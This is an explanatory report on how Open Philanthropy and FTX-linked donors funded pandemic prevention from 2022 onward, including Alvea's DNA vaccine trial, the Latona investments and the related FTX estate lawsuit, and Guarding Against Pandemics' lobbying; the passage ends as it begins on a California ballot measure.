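# Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund in biosecurity funding, 2022 and after

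## Two funders of pandemic prevention in 2022

Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and withstand dangerous outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Governments pay for most of it. *Biosecurity*, an early write-up by the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, put 2012 US federal spending in the field at nearly $6 billion and described philanthropy's role as quite limited.

By 2022, two donors with similar aims were paying for much of the private work on preventing catastrophic pandemics. One was Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The other was a cluster of foundations, companies and campaign groups around Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the crypto exchange FTX. Large sums from Bankman-Fried began arriving in early 2022 and stopped that November, when FTX went bankrupt.

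Both donors had roots in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and careers do the most good. Both also leaned towards its longtermist wing, which gives priority to the long-run future. Longtermist funders care about pandemics in general, but far more about the rare one that could end civilisation, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing. This priority explains much of what the two donors funded and much of the criticism they received.

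### Open Philanthropy's program

Open Philanthropy was supporting the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a policy research group in Baltimore, by October 2016. In January 2017 it added $16 million over three years, or a little over $5 million a year, for general operations and a new initiative on pathogens that could cause a global catastrophe. Open Philanthropy (2017) called this its largest biosecurity grant to date. A second three-year grant of $20,192,755, or nearly $7 million a year, followed in September 2019 (Open Philanthropy, *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*, 2019).

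Jaime Yassif was Open Philanthropy's program officer for biosecurity in the early years. Yassif then joined the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington security non-profit that had received Open Philanthropy grants in October 2017 and July 2018, partly to build an index of how well countries are prepared for epidemics. When the non-profit announced Yassif's arrival, it also reported another grant from Open Philanthropy. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who investigated the 2019 Johns Hopkins grant, went on to lead Open Philanthropy's biosecurity program. The Council on Strategic Risks, a security policy institute, was another regular grantee. It received $410,000 in March 2020 and $2,050,000 that November, both for preventing biological weapons.

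Open Philanthropy's biosecurity program focused on "global catastrophic biological risks", meaning events that could derail or destroy human civilisation in the long term. Claire Zabel, a program officer who then spent about half her time on biosecurity, explained this focus in a conference talk, *Open Philanthropy Project Biosecurity Update (2018)*. Helping people alive today was mainly the role of other Open Philanthropy programs. The biosecurity program therefore favoured things that are useful only in a terrible emergency, since people working on day-to-day health problems have little reason to develop them. Zabel's example was antiviral drugs that interfere with the body's own protein-folding machinery, which viruses hijack. The side effects would be too severe for treating a common cold but might be acceptable against a virus likely to kill the patient.

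Berger writes in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy recommended more than $650 million in grants across all its causes in 2022, up from roughly $400 million in 2021. About 30% of everything it had given through 2022 went to longtermist areas, and biosecurity shared that portion with AI risk and community building. The 2022 biosecurity grants that Berger highlighted included support for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a degree program at Johns Hopkins, and research at Columbia University on far-UVC, a band of ultraviolet light that can reduce airborne transmission. Open Philanthropy's scientific research team also funded pandemic work outside the biosecurity program, joining the Gates and Novo Nordisk foundations in an effort to discover antivirals.

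### The complaint about a dominant funder

Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, objected to this influence in 2019. In *Will splashy philanthropy cause the biosecurity field to focus on the wrong risks?*, Lentzos argued that biological risks range from natural disease through laboratory accidents and recklessness to deliberate misuse, and that global catastrophe is among the least likely outcomes. Yet Open Philanthropy's money, Lentzos argued, was directing much of the field's experienced research capacity toward catastrophic risks. Lentzos warned that such heavy investment "may irreversibly transform the field's collective thinking, scope of inquiry, and policy responses", and objected that the money had arrived faster than scholars could examine its effects, from a donor not accountable to voters.

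The judgement that catastrophe is unlikely rests on earlier work by Lentzos, who argued that synthetic biology is not easy because building a dangerous virus from scratch is hard and even experts struggle to enhance existing pathogens. Terrorists have shown little interest in biological weapons of mass destruction and would face serious technical and logistical barriers if they wanted one.

Readers replied on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. One, a professional adviser to philanthropists, thought the argument treated the field's resources as fixed, and suggested asking whether Open Philanthropy should fund other biosecurity work as well. This reader also defended private funding, arguing that elected governments plan a few years ahead and future generations cannot vote. Another wanted the case made in terms of expected value, which multiplies the size of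 a loss by its probability, so an unlikely but enormous loss can outweigh a likely but limited one. Zabel had already conceded part of the argument in 2018, calling it very reasonable to worry that speculative concerns would draw effort away from people who are suffering now.

The two sides disagreed less about probability than it seemed, since Open Philanthropy's staff also thought these events unlikely in any given year. They disagreed about whether the stakes make up for the low probability, which biology can't settle. Lentzos's point about concentration is harder to answer. A field has a limited number of experienced people in the short run, and the forum member who opened the discussion reported, from private conversations, that the new grants had moved some established researchers onto catastrophic risks. Those researchers welcomed a major new funder but were wary of how suddenly the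 fundable topics had changed. A second large donor with its own views might have eased the problem.

### How FTX's giving was organised

The second donor, the FTX Foundation, came three years later. It was the philanthropic arm of the FTX companies. Bankman-Fried was its main funder, and his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made major contributions. The Future Fund was the part of the foundation concerned with humanity's long-term prospects. The Bankman-Fried family had a separate foundation, Building a Stronger Future, and Bankman-Fried also funded a lobbying group, Guarding Against Pandemics, and bought stakes in vaccine and drug companies. Counting only Future Fund grants therefore leaves out a good part of the FTX money spent on biosecurity.

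The FTX Future Fund opened to the public on February 28, 2022. In its launch post (FTX Future Fund, 2022), it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. It wanted "massively scalable" projects that might grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Non-profits and companies could apply for any amount. The version of the announcement on the fund's own website, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Announcing the Future Fund*, also promised "big bets" and no micromanagement.

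The Future Fund launched with a team of four: Nick Beckstead as chief executive, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and the philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism. Beckstead had come from Open Philanthropy. The fund copied Open Philanthropy's rule that universities may add no more than 10% to a grant for overheads, and in June its staff listed "colleagues at Open Philanthropy" when thanking the people they relied on extensively.

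The shared thinking went further than staffing. In January 2022, a month before the launch, Snyder-Beattie and Alley published a list of longtermist biosecurity projects. Snyder-Beattie was by then running Open Philanthropy's program, and Ethan Alley was a biosecurity researcher. They thought that most of the projects could each cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% or more of its current level:

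- an early detection centre that sequences all the genetic material in samples from travellers, so that it can catch pathogens nobody has seen before, for less than $50 million a year;
- protective suits and masks good enough for extreme events and cheap enough for the US government to stockpile 100 million units;
- ways to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, which had a staff of four and no means of verification;
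- sterilisation by physical means such as ultraviolet light, which is difficult to engineer a pathogen around;
- refuges in which a rotating group of people would always be in quarantine, at a rough $100 million to $300 million each.

Several of the Future Fund's biosecurity ideas drew directly on this list. One was an early detection centre, which FTX Future Fund's *The Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition* (2022) used as its model entry when it offered $5,000 for each new idea the fund adopted. Both versions say that existing systems look almost exclusively for known pathogens and that "we could do a lot better" with pathogen-agnostic ones, and both propose a full metagenomic scan. Fønix Logistics, a start-up formed to build shelters against biological weapons, pointed out that such shelters were on the fund's list too. Beckstead had written about shelters as early as 2014.

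The fund's own ideas included regulation that would permit, in a crisis, public health measures whose risks outweigh their benefits in normal times. They also included a standing capacity to develop emergency vaccines, with factories on call and trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The two donors differed somewhat on vaccines. The Future Fund's largest early biosecurity commitment was to a vaccine company. Snyder-Beattie and Alley were not yet ready to recommend vaccines and drugs as a general area for large projects, partly because some of the underlying technology, such as using viruses to deliver a vaccine, could also help people who want to engineer viruses.

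### Where the biosecurity money came from

The fund presented 2022 as a test of ways to give money away quickly, and it used three.

The FTX Future Fund's regranting trial let outsiders make the first decision on grants. The fund gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars, and let others recommend grants without a budget. Staff screened each recommendation for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, usually within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors based on the number and apparent quality of their grants. It set aside more than $100 million for the trial.

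The open call was a conventional application round run unusually fast. Applicants had three weeks to apply, more than 1,700 did, and the fund accepted 69, or 4%. Staff-led grants were ordinary grants to projects the team came across and decided to fund.

By June the FTX Future Fund (2022) had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. It listed 30 of these, worth about $30 million, under "biorisk and recovery from catastrophe", a category that covers rebuilding after disasters as well as biosecurity.

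| Channel | All grants | All money | Biorisk and recovery grants | Biorisk and recovery money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | 11 | $1M |
| Open call | 69 | $27M | 16 | $12M |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | 3 | $18M |
| Total | 262 | $132M | 30 | $30M |

(Rounding accounts for the small mismatches in the two money columns.)

Around 60% of the Future Fund's biorisk money came from three staff decisions. One of them, a $10 million investment in the vaccine developer HelixNano, made up a third of the total. Regranting, the fund's main experiment, supplied about 3%. The regrantors were a broad group who were mostly interested in AI, where they made 60 grants worth $11 million.

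In the Future Fund's June totals, biorisk received $30 million across 30 grants and AI received $20 million across 76, although Snyder-Beattie and Alley, writing as biosecurity specialists, had guessed that AI might be 10 to 100 times more important from a purely longtermist point of view. The totals are weak evidence that the fund ranked pandemics above AI, because without the HelixNano grant each area received about $20 million. Biosecurity included expensive projects such as clinical trials, while AI safety in early 2022 consisted largely of people who needed salaries.

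The staff liked regranting best. They would not otherwise have heard of most of the grants, and regranting took less than half as much of their time per dollar as the open call. They estimated that about 80% of the regranted money went to projects they would probably have been happy to fund without deferring to the regrantor. More than half of the regrantors had not yet made a grant.

The Future Fund's staff thought the open call was "fine" and had no plans to repeat it soon. It had taken about twice as long as they hoped and had mostly failed to attract founders from outside effective altruism. They judged its success at finding relevant projects the fund might otherwise have missed "as expected in biosecurity, worse in other areas", and 44% of the open call's money went to biorisk. A funder concerned only with pandemics could reasonably have ranked the channels differently.

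The Future Fund team had expected that the best staff-led grants would mostly have found funding anyway, and reported that its experience confirmed this. The remark was about the staff-led channel as a whole, of which biorisk was a quarter, so it doesn't show that any particular grant would have been funded anyway. But the table shows that most of the fund's biorisk money went through this channel, where the fund thought it made the least difference. The team made all these assessments less than four months after the fund's launch. It was judging how promising the grants looked and how long they took to make, and had only begun work on a standard way to estimate cost-effectiveness.

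### Shared grantees and new ones

The clearest case of overlap is SecureBio, a non-profit that grew out of the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Future Fund gave it $1.2 million, through the open call, to hire key staff who would work on screening all orders for synthetic DNA, an early warning system, and better protective equipment for essential workers. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,420,937 to SecureBio over three years for research on reducing risks from advanced biotechnology. The two grants are close in size and purpose, and either donor could plausibly have covered both.

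Open Philanthropy committed nearly $2.5 million to the Council on Strategic Risks in 2020, two years before the council won money in the Future Fund's open call for work on the bioweapons treaty. Johns Hopkins also benefited from both funders, though less directly. A Future Fund regrantor read a paper on that treaty by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and recommended $175,000 so that Leach could research biosecurity at the Center for Health Security. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down a law firm. Open Philanthropy had been funding the centre for over five years by then.

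The fund also supported two organisations that work on policy: the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank on science and innovation, and 1Day Sooner, which advocates for volunteers in trials that deliberately infect people to test vaccines.

The less familiar names were mostly inventors and engineers. Greg Liu at Virginia Tech and Michael Robkin received open-call grants for better protective equipment. Justin Mares got $140,000 to study whether electromagnetic radiation can inactivate viruses, and Emilio Alarcon at the University of Ottawa was also working on sterilisation. Michael Jacob of MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, had a project on the treaty. A regrant of $150,000 paid for a memoir by Moncef Slaoui, who had directed Operation Warp Speed, the American program to speed up the development of Covid-19 vaccines.

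None of these people's projects appears among the two dozen or so biosecurity grants that Open Philanthropy listed from about 2023 to 2025, most of which went to established centres, universities and specialist non-profits. The projects seem to have been funded because there was a second donor. Their subjects were less novel than the recipients, since protective equipment, physical sterilisation and the treaty were all on the January list, and Open Philanthropy was already paying for ultraviolet research at Columbia. As an answer to Lentzos, the Future Fund widened the range of people who could get money for work on catastrophic risks but largely kept the same choice of risks.

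All of these sums are commitments, which can change or lapse before anyone is paid. The June total covered grants the fund had decided to make, some of them for "up to" a given amount, and the staff expected to add about $25 million more once they had settled the details. A reader noticed that a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator for new charities, was on the fund's website on August 31, 2022 but was later missing. Open Philanthropy publishes the amounts it has recommended, often for several years at once, and sometimes revises them. Its database has shown one SecureBio grant for pathogen early warning at $340,000 and at $570,000, and it updated the 2019 Johns Hopkins figure in July 2022, almost three years after the award.

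## Vaccine and drug companies: Alvea, HelixNano and the Latona investments

The largest FTX payments for pandemic work went to companies. The Block's *FTX administrators file to recover $71M* reports that FTX and its sister firm Alameda Research put about $71.5 million into the life sciences between February and October 2022. That is more than twice what the Future Fund had committed to biorisk grants by June.

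Open Philanthropy had been buying stakes in companies for longer. Open Philanthropy's *Icosavax* describes a $6.5 million investment in August 2020 to help the company develop vaccines from virus-like particles, including one for Covid-19. Open Philanthropy also invested $1 million, through the antiviral effort it shared with other foundations, in Eradivir, which was working on an influenza drug. An investor may get money back to spend again, and a company can raise private capital for the expensive later trials. But a company needs a market, and the products that longtermist funders want most are for emergencies that may never happen.

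### Alvea's vaccine

Alvea, a start-up in Cambridge, Massachusetts, wanted to protect poor countries against Omicron, the Covid-19 variant that the World Health Organization reported in November 2021. Its two chief executives were Ethan Alley, who wrote the January project list with Snyder-Beattie, and Grigory Khimulya, who also ran a company that designed antibodies. When Alvea designed its vaccine, more than 60% of people worldwide had received at least one dose of a Covid-19 vaccine, compared with 13.7% in low-income countries.

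A DNA vaccine gives the body's cells a gene, and they make the protein it encodes. Alvea's vaccine used plasmids, small rings of DNA that carried the gene for Omicron's spike protein. Cells near the injection copy the gene into messenger RNA (mRNA) and use the mRNA to build the protein, which the immune system learns to recognise. An mRNA vaccine skips the copying step by delivering the mRNA directly. Developers can adapt either kind quickly, since a new variant requires only a new sequence.

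DNA is much more stable than mRNA, which needs cold storage. Alvea (2022) planned a vaccine containing only plasmids and salt water. It would keep at room temperature, and existing plasmid factories around the world could make it.

The disadvantage of DNA vaccines is a weak immune response. Schons, Odendahl and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *Safety and immunogenicity of DNA omicron booster Alveavax-v1.2* that antibody responses to DNA vaccines had been small even in people receiving their first course. Some developers compensate with needle-free injectors or electric pulses that help DNA enter cells. Alvea used ordinary needles because even poor clinics have them, and added nothing to the vaccine to stimulate the immune system. It hoped a single dose would be enough for people who already had some immunity from vaccination and infection.

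A vaccine-manufacturing specialist who had talked with Alvea's staff later suspected some of them of contempt for the big drug companies. One senior person had blamed a competitor's poor results on incompetence, though the problem might have been plasmid vaccines in general. A former employee replied that the team knew about the low efficacy. As far as the employee could tell, nobody else was developing a booster suited to poor countries, and nobody had tested whether a plasmid booster would work against a new variant in people with existing immunity. The employee called this the riskiest of Alvea's bets, but one worth testing.

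### How fast Alvea was

Alvea gained much of its speed by using what already existed. It modelled its vaccine on ZyCoV-D, a DNA vaccine that India had authorised for emergency use, and inserted the new gene into a well-known plasmid. It hired several contractors at once for manufacturing, animal tests and parts of the trial set-up, because a delay at any one could have stopped the whole project, and dropped those that performed poorly. It also kept calling manufacturers until it found one that could meet its schedule, whereas most companies would stop after three to five had given similar delivery dates.

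The team considered at least ten locations for the trial, shortlisted Australia, Canada and South Africa, and filed in more than one country. It chose South Africa for its suitable volunteers, clear rules, quick decisions and reputable regulator. In February 2022 Alvea expected to start human trials as early as March, but it did not screen its first volunteers until June 30.

Schons and colleagues counted 174 days from Alvea's founding to the start of the trial. Alvea claims a narrow record, as the fastest start-up to go from founding to a Phase 1 trial, the first stage of human testing, which is mainly about safety. The record also depends on which founding date is used. The launch announcement gave January 2022, which fits the 174 days, but Alvea's closure statement put the start in late 2021, which would make the interval six months or slightly more.

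Pfizer and Moderna started trials roughly two months after receiving the coronavirus's genetic sequence. Alvea was slower, with seven months between the first reports of Omicron and its first volunteers, although BA.2, the sub-variant its vaccine targeted, drew attention only some weeks into 2022. The comparison is not a fair test of Alvea's effort, because Pfizer and Moderna already had staff, money and their own mRNA technology, but in an outbreak the time from sequence to trial matters more than the age of the company.

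Alvea showed that a mostly inexperienced team could come within a few months of the largest drug companies. One former employee with 15 years in the industry placed the project among the fastest 0.1% of the past 35 years. The employee thought most biotech companies were too cautious, adding months to a schedule to remove a tiny risk.

### An ambiguous trial

The trial enrolled 130 healthy adults at seven South African sites. All had received one dose of the Janssen vaccine at least 60 days earlier, and about 80% had also had Covid-19. Alvea assigned them at random to one of four doses of its own vaccine or to a Janssen booster. Participants and clinic staff knew which vaccine each person got, but laboratory staff did not.

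The main measure of immune response was the change in antibodies against the BA.2 spike protein after 28 days. In the table, 1 means no change and 2 would mean a doubling.

| Group | Participants | Change in antibodies (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Alvea, 0.5 mg into the skin | 20 | 1.15 (0.72 to 1.83) |
| Alvea, 2 mg into the skin | 40 | 0.94 (0.66 to 1.33) |
| Alvea, 8 mg into the skin | 20 | 1.01 (0.61 to 1.66) |
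| Alvea, 8 mg under the skin | 10 | 1.04 (0.41 to 2.62) |
| Janssen booster | 40 | 1.33 (0.91 to 1.95) |

No group had a clear rise in antibodies, and the largest Alvea dose did no better than one a sixteenth its size. The Janssen booster, a licensed vaccine known to work, didn't produce a clear rise either, so the result doesn't show that Alvea's vaccine failed. Schons and colleagues suspect that participants already had too many antibodies for another dose to add many. Levels before the injection were comparable to those Pfizer measured after a booster in one of its own trials. Among the 25 participants with no sign of earlier infection, antibodies tended to rise more in the low-dose and Janssen groups. This fits the explanation, but 25 people across five groups are too few to confirm it.

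It is unknown whether the vaccine protected anyone. Only one infection was recorded during the study, and Alvea never ran the planned tests of cellular immunity, which can protect people even when antibodies don't rise. The safety results were good, with no serious illness linked to the vaccine. Of the people who had it injected into the skin, 15% reported pain that day, compared with 42.5% of the Janssen group, though fatigue was more common with Alvea's vaccine. The vaccine stayed stable at room temperature for at least six months, as promised.

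Alvea paid for the trial and employed several of the paper's authors, but it released the full data in 2023, two years before the journal article appeared. Few companies compare an experimental Covid-19 vaccine with a licensed one so early, and the result is informative only because of that comparison.

### Who paid for Alvea, and why it closed

Open Philanthropy funded Alvea both indirectly and directly. Its *Good Forever* lists $4,905,066 over two years, dated February 2022, for a foundation that was to pass the money on to biosecurity projects. Most of it went to Alvea. Open Philanthropy's *Alvea* lists a direct investment of $5 million in May 2022. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists a further $1.25 million that October in its *Alvea*. The total was therefore between $8.7 million and $11.2 million.

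The January list stopped short of recommending vaccines as a general area for large projects. Within months, the program run by one of its authors had invested in a vaccine company run by the other. This was consistent with the list, since a funder can like one company without liking the whole area. The connection between funder and company does show how small the field was.

No FTX investment in Alvea is documented. Alvea thanked investors and donors in its closure statement without naming them, and the Future Fund did not mention the company in its June 2022 update.

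Alvea dropped its first vaccine during the trial's follow-up period. The company had planned to release a new version for each variant, but variants began to appear faster, and regulators began to approve updated mRNA vaccines more quickly, which left less room for a newcomer. The weak antibody results also contributed to the decision.

Alvea then looked for drugs and vaccines developed by others that it could move quickly into trials. It was most interested in vaccines that people could inhale as a dry powder, and in therapeutic interfering particles, a type of RNA drug that should be hard for viruses to evolve resistance to. Every candidate was either unconvincing or too far from human testing. So Alvea combined the most promising technologies into a second Covid-19 vaccine, which people would inhale without assistance and which was meant to work against many variants. It gave itself about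 four months to apply for a trial. Early experiments were encouraging for two of the three core technologies, but not encouraging enough, so Alvea held back the application.

By then money was short. Alvea had grown to about 35 people in its first few months and didn't deal with its spending until the start of 2023, when it began two rounds of layoffs. It also tried to sell other biotech companies help with moving faster. In pilot projects, staff found ways to cut 12 to 15 months from clients' schedules, at least on paper.

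In November 2023 Alvea announced that it was closing and returning its remaining money to investors. One co-founder was optimistic about the commercial prospects but thought the team's time might be better spent elsewhere, while other executives doubted that the business would succeed. They all concluded that the new strategy would take too long to do much good, with too little certainty and profit. The co-founder also regretted that Alvea had an unusual ownership structure, which made fundraising harder, and that the team didn't think about long-term strategy until the first sprint was over.

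None of them attributed the closure to FTX's collapse, though the co-founder recalled that philanthropic money for expensive projects had fallen sharply at about the same time as venture capital for young biotech companies. FTX's failure was presumably part of the fall in philanthropic money, but Alvea still had money when it closed. One forum reader, used to charities that carry on long after their staff have stopped believing in them, was most impressed by the refund. Part of the research team moved to Panoplia Laboratories, a new non-profit that does early work on vaccines and drugs for pandemics.

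### HelixNano

HelixNano was developing a single Covid-19 vaccine meant to work against every variant, rather than responding to new variants as they emerged, as Alvea had first planned. The FTX Future Fund committed $10 million to pay for laboratory and animal work and a Phase 1 trial. Each donor therefore risked roughly $10 million on a start-up's first human trial of a Covid-19 vaccine. Alvea's experience supports HelixNano's choice of target, and Alvea's second candidate had much the same aim.

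The fund announced the investment five months before FTX failed, and it is unclear whether HelixNano received the full sum or completed the trial. In 2023 the FTX estate, the bankrupt firms under new management, sued companies over life-science investments, but HelixNano was not among them.

### Latona and Platform Life Sciences

Those investments were made mainly through Latona Bioscience Group, a non-profit that Bankman-Fried set up in the Bahamas in May 2022. He hired Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former Jane Street trader, to lead it. Latona presented itself as part of the FTX Foundation, but its money came directly from FTX and Alameda.

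About three quarters of the $71.5 million went to Platform Life Sciences, a Canadian company, which received $53.25 million according to *TOGETHER Files 2 extra*, a newsletter article based largely on court filings. The remaining $18 million or so went to Lumen Bioscience, GreenLight Biosciences, Genetic Networks, 4J Therapeutics and Riboscience.

Platform was a clinical trial company. It ran the TOGETHER trial, which tested drugs such as the antidepressant fluvoxamine against Covid-19, and planned to sell trials to other companies for $10.4 million to $35.75 million each. A standing trial network could be very useful in a new pandemic, when doctors need to find out quickly which existing drugs work.

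The amount, $53.25 million, is harder to explain. In its pitch to FTX, Platform put its costs at just over $800,000 a quarter in mid-2022, rising to as much as $10 million a quarter by the end of 2023. The money would have lasted 16 years at the first rate and a little over one year at the second. Platform carried out only one trial between receiving the money and November 2023. GreenLight had announced another, of a universal Covid-19 vaccine in Rwanda, but shelved it before it began.

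Platform received a $3.25 million gift, $35 million for a right to future shares, and a $15 million advance under a purchase agreement. The right to future shares would give Latona about 54% of the company if Platform raised more capital.

### The estate's lawsuit

In July 2023 the estate sued Latona, the FTX Foundation, Bankman-Fried, Rheingans-Yoo, Beckstead and the six companies. Its lawyers called Latona a "sham". They argued that the payments were for Bankman-Fried's "personal aggrandizement", The Block reported.

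According to the complaint, Rheingans-Yoo asked FTX's venture arm in May 2022 to wire $50 million to Platform because Latona had no bank account yet. The complaint alleged that the share agreement covered only $35 million, that Rheingans-Yoo had only an email for the other $15 million, and that nobody tried to draw up a formal contract until September. It also quoted Beckstead calling the investments "ill-advised and not well-evaluated", and alleged that one went ahead after Beckstead had described it as unattractive. It did not allege that Beckstead or Rheingans-Yoo knew about the fraud at FTX.

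The estate also argued that Latona had often paid far more than the stakes were worth, usually without any valuation. The price matters because a company that gave fair value in return can use that as a defence. The test is awkward for philanthropy because a donor who cares about preventing pandemics may sensibly pay more than a commercial investor would. That could justify a high price, but not paying $15 million on the basis of an email. The allegation that Bankman-Fried and Rheingans-Yoo meant to profit personally was weaker. Any profits would have gone to a non-profit, and the estate's lawyers made the claim "upon information and belief", the usual wording for something they could not yet prove.

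Latona and Rheingans-Yoo denied all the allegations, but by the end of October 2023 they had reached a tentative deal with the estate. Latona would hand over its interests in the five smaller companies, and the estate would drop its other claims against those companies and Beckstead. The deal depended on the estate recognising Rheingans-Yoo's claim for $993,611.08 in unpaid salary and bonus, which the estate disputed.

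Platform did not join the deal and argued that an American court had no authority over a Canadian company. The estate replied that most of Platform's executives were based in the United States. In December 2023, the bankruptcy judge refused to dismiss the case and let the estate gather more evidence on jurisdiction (Dorsey, 2023, *Alameda Research Ltd. & FTX Trading Ltd. v. Platform Life Sciences Inc*). According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's digest of the ruling, *Alameda Rsch. Ltd. v. Platform Life Scis. Inc*, the judge did so because the estate had already presented competent evidence of Platform's American ties.

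A month later the estate asked the court to approve a $16 million settlement of a suit over philanthropic gifts to entities tied to Bankman-Fried (Wittenberg, 2024, *FTX Strikes $16M Deal To End Donations Clawback Suit*). This was probably the Latona suit, since the description and timing both fit. If so, the settlement was less than a quarter of the $71.5 million.

The dispute over Rheingans-Yoo's pay lasted longer. He wanted $650,000 of the bonus to go to 1Day Sooner, an advocacy group for trial volunteers, which the Future Fund had also supported. The trust that now collects money for FTX's creditors objected. In January 2026 Judge Karen Owens ruled that the trust had no credible basis for objecting (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-FTX Employee Can Give Bonus to Effective Altruism Group*, 2026). The trust also faced sanctions, and the judge thought its efforts had harmed everyone involved (Sullivan,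 *FTX Trust Hit With Sanctions After Ch. 11 Donation Fight Loss*, 2026). Two days after the hearing, the trust filed notice of an appeal to the federal district court in Delaware (Bloomberg Law, *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee's Donation of Bonus Pay*, 2026).

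## Guarding Against Pandemics and the California ballot measure

Gabe Bankman-Fried, Sam's younger brother, founded Guarding Against Pandemics (GAP) in 2020 to campaign for public spending on pandemic prevention in the United States. He had been a trader at Jane Street and then a congressional aide. A political campaign can cost about as much as a stake in a vaccine start-up, and a successful one could direct billions of dollars of public money to prevention.

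Guarding Against Pandemics (GAP) was a lobbying non-profit with a linked political action committee (PAC), which collects donations and passes them to candidates. Sam Bankman-Fried paid for much of the lobbying, but federal law limited each person's donations to the PAC to $5,000 a year, so GAP asked members of the effective altruism movement for many small donations. It called itself non-partisan and promised to support politicians from both parties.

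### The $30 billion plan

GAP's main aim was to win $30 billion in federal funding for vaccine and treatment research, early detection, testing and emergency stockpiles. The White House proposed that sum in 2021 as part of its $2.25 trillion American Jobs Plan. That summer, Democrats in Congress were trying to fit many priorities into a $3.5 trillion bill that could pass without Republican votes. The $30 billion was less than 1% of the total, but by early August Democrats were considering only $5 billion (Common Dreams, 2021).

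GAP hired a lobbying firm and bought two rounds of advertising, each costing at least $100,000. Gabe Bankman-Fried also met Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. In The Hill's *Schumer pressed on pandemic preparedness funding in meeting with advocate*, Bankman-Fried described members of Congress as receptive to the idea but unwilling to commit to the full $30 billion. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, was pressing for that amount in the House. That September the White House published a ten-year, $65 billion preparedness plan, and GAP presented its request as a first payment towards it.

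A smaller version of the bill, without the $30 billion, became law in August 2022 as the Inflation Reduction Act. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Guarding Against Pandemics* lists that act among the bills GAP worked on, along with the PREVENT Pandemics Act and the annual health budgets.

GAP lost despite a strong economic case. The Institute for Progress' *Preventing Pandemics Requires Funding* (2022) put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens once a century, the average loss is $160 billion a year, and the article argued that the government could justify spending up to that much on prevention. That is an upper limit, since it assumes the spending would prevent every such pandemic. But $30 billion would have paid for itself by reducing the damage from one such pandemic by about 0.2%.

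The political case was weaker. Gabe Bankman-Fried and Winter argued in *Memo* that voters supported the spending, citing a July survey by the polling group Data for Progress, but voters can approve of something in a poll without raising it with their representative. According to someone who heard him speak in autumn 2022, Gabe Bankman-Fried said that Democratic leaders had asked members for their top three priorities before deciding what to cut, and that few or none named pandemics. A former senior Biden official privately gave a similar explanation, that constituents were not demanding the money.

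The American Prospect had described this danger while the bill was still being negotiated. When a bill has a fixed upper limit, items without a popular constituency are cut first, however cost-effective they are. Some experts had hoped that a small, uncontroversial item could pass unnoticed. Advertising and meetings with leaders could put pandemic money on the agenda but gave few members a reason to defend it.

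### Protect Our Future and Carrick Flynn

The Bankman-Frieds also tried to influence who was elected to Congress through Protect Our Future, a super PAC. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Pete D'Abrosca, writing for a conservative news site, reported from federal filings that Protect Our Future raised about $28.5 million in 2022, including $27 million from Sam Bankman-Fried: $9 million in February, $4 million in March, $10 million in April and $4 million in June.

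The super PAC supported 27 candidates, all in Democratic primaries. It spent about $10 million, more than a third of its money, on Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who ran for the House of Representatives in Oregon and lost the primary.

Supporters of such spending pointed out that government budgets are far larger than anything private donors could give. They also thought that almost nobody who took catastrophic pandemics seriously had tried lobbying or campaign donations, and that Congress might briefly be willing to listen because of Covid-19. Helping candidates could build lasting relationships with people who decide budgets, but it could do little to help secure the $30 billion, because any new members elected in November 2022 would take office after the bill had passed.

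Critics suspected that the real purpose was to help FTX, which wanted favourable rules for crypto. One effective altruist linked 16 of the 27 candidates to crypto, through friendly statements or seats on committees that oversee it, though at least one of the committee listings was out of date. Other readers asked how many members of Congress without Bankman-Fried's support were also friendly to crypto, but nobody had worked this out. Web3Forward, a crypto industry PAC, spent money on 14 candidates, eight of whom were also on Protect Our Future's list. This overlap is stronger evidence, but it could also have arisen because politicians hostile to crypto did not want money from its best-known billionaire.

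The Bankman-Frieds insisted that their groups were about pandemic preparedness and not crypto policy. GAP's support for Torres shows why it is hard to tell, since he promoted crypto but had also been one of the clearest advocates in Congress for the full $30 billion. One forum member argued that the donor's motive hardly mattered. Politicians know who funded their campaigns and who will decide whether to fund them again, so a donor with business before Congress gains influence even if he wants only to prevent pandemics. The brothers' denials did not answer that objection, which applies to any group that depends on one such donor.

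The charge of partisanship is easier to assess, because Protect Our Future endorsed only Democrats, whereas GAP's own PAC was meant to help both parties. Protect Our Future's choice of races also puzzled some Democratic supporters, who thought that spending to defeat Republicans would have done more for President Biden's pandemic plan than spending on Democratic primaries. In a safe seat, however, the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress, and the winner may stay for decades. Supporting primary candidates is therefore a reasonable way to gain long-term allies, though not to secure votes in Congress quickly.

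### The California tax

GAP and Open Philanthropy both paid for the same ballot measure campaign in California. State law lets citizens put a proposed law or constitutional amendment to a vote if they collect enough signatures. In September 2021, Max Henderson and Anna Maybach proposed the California Pandemic Early Detection and Prevention Act. Henderson was a former Google executive who had helped start the Covid-tracking site Covid Act Now.

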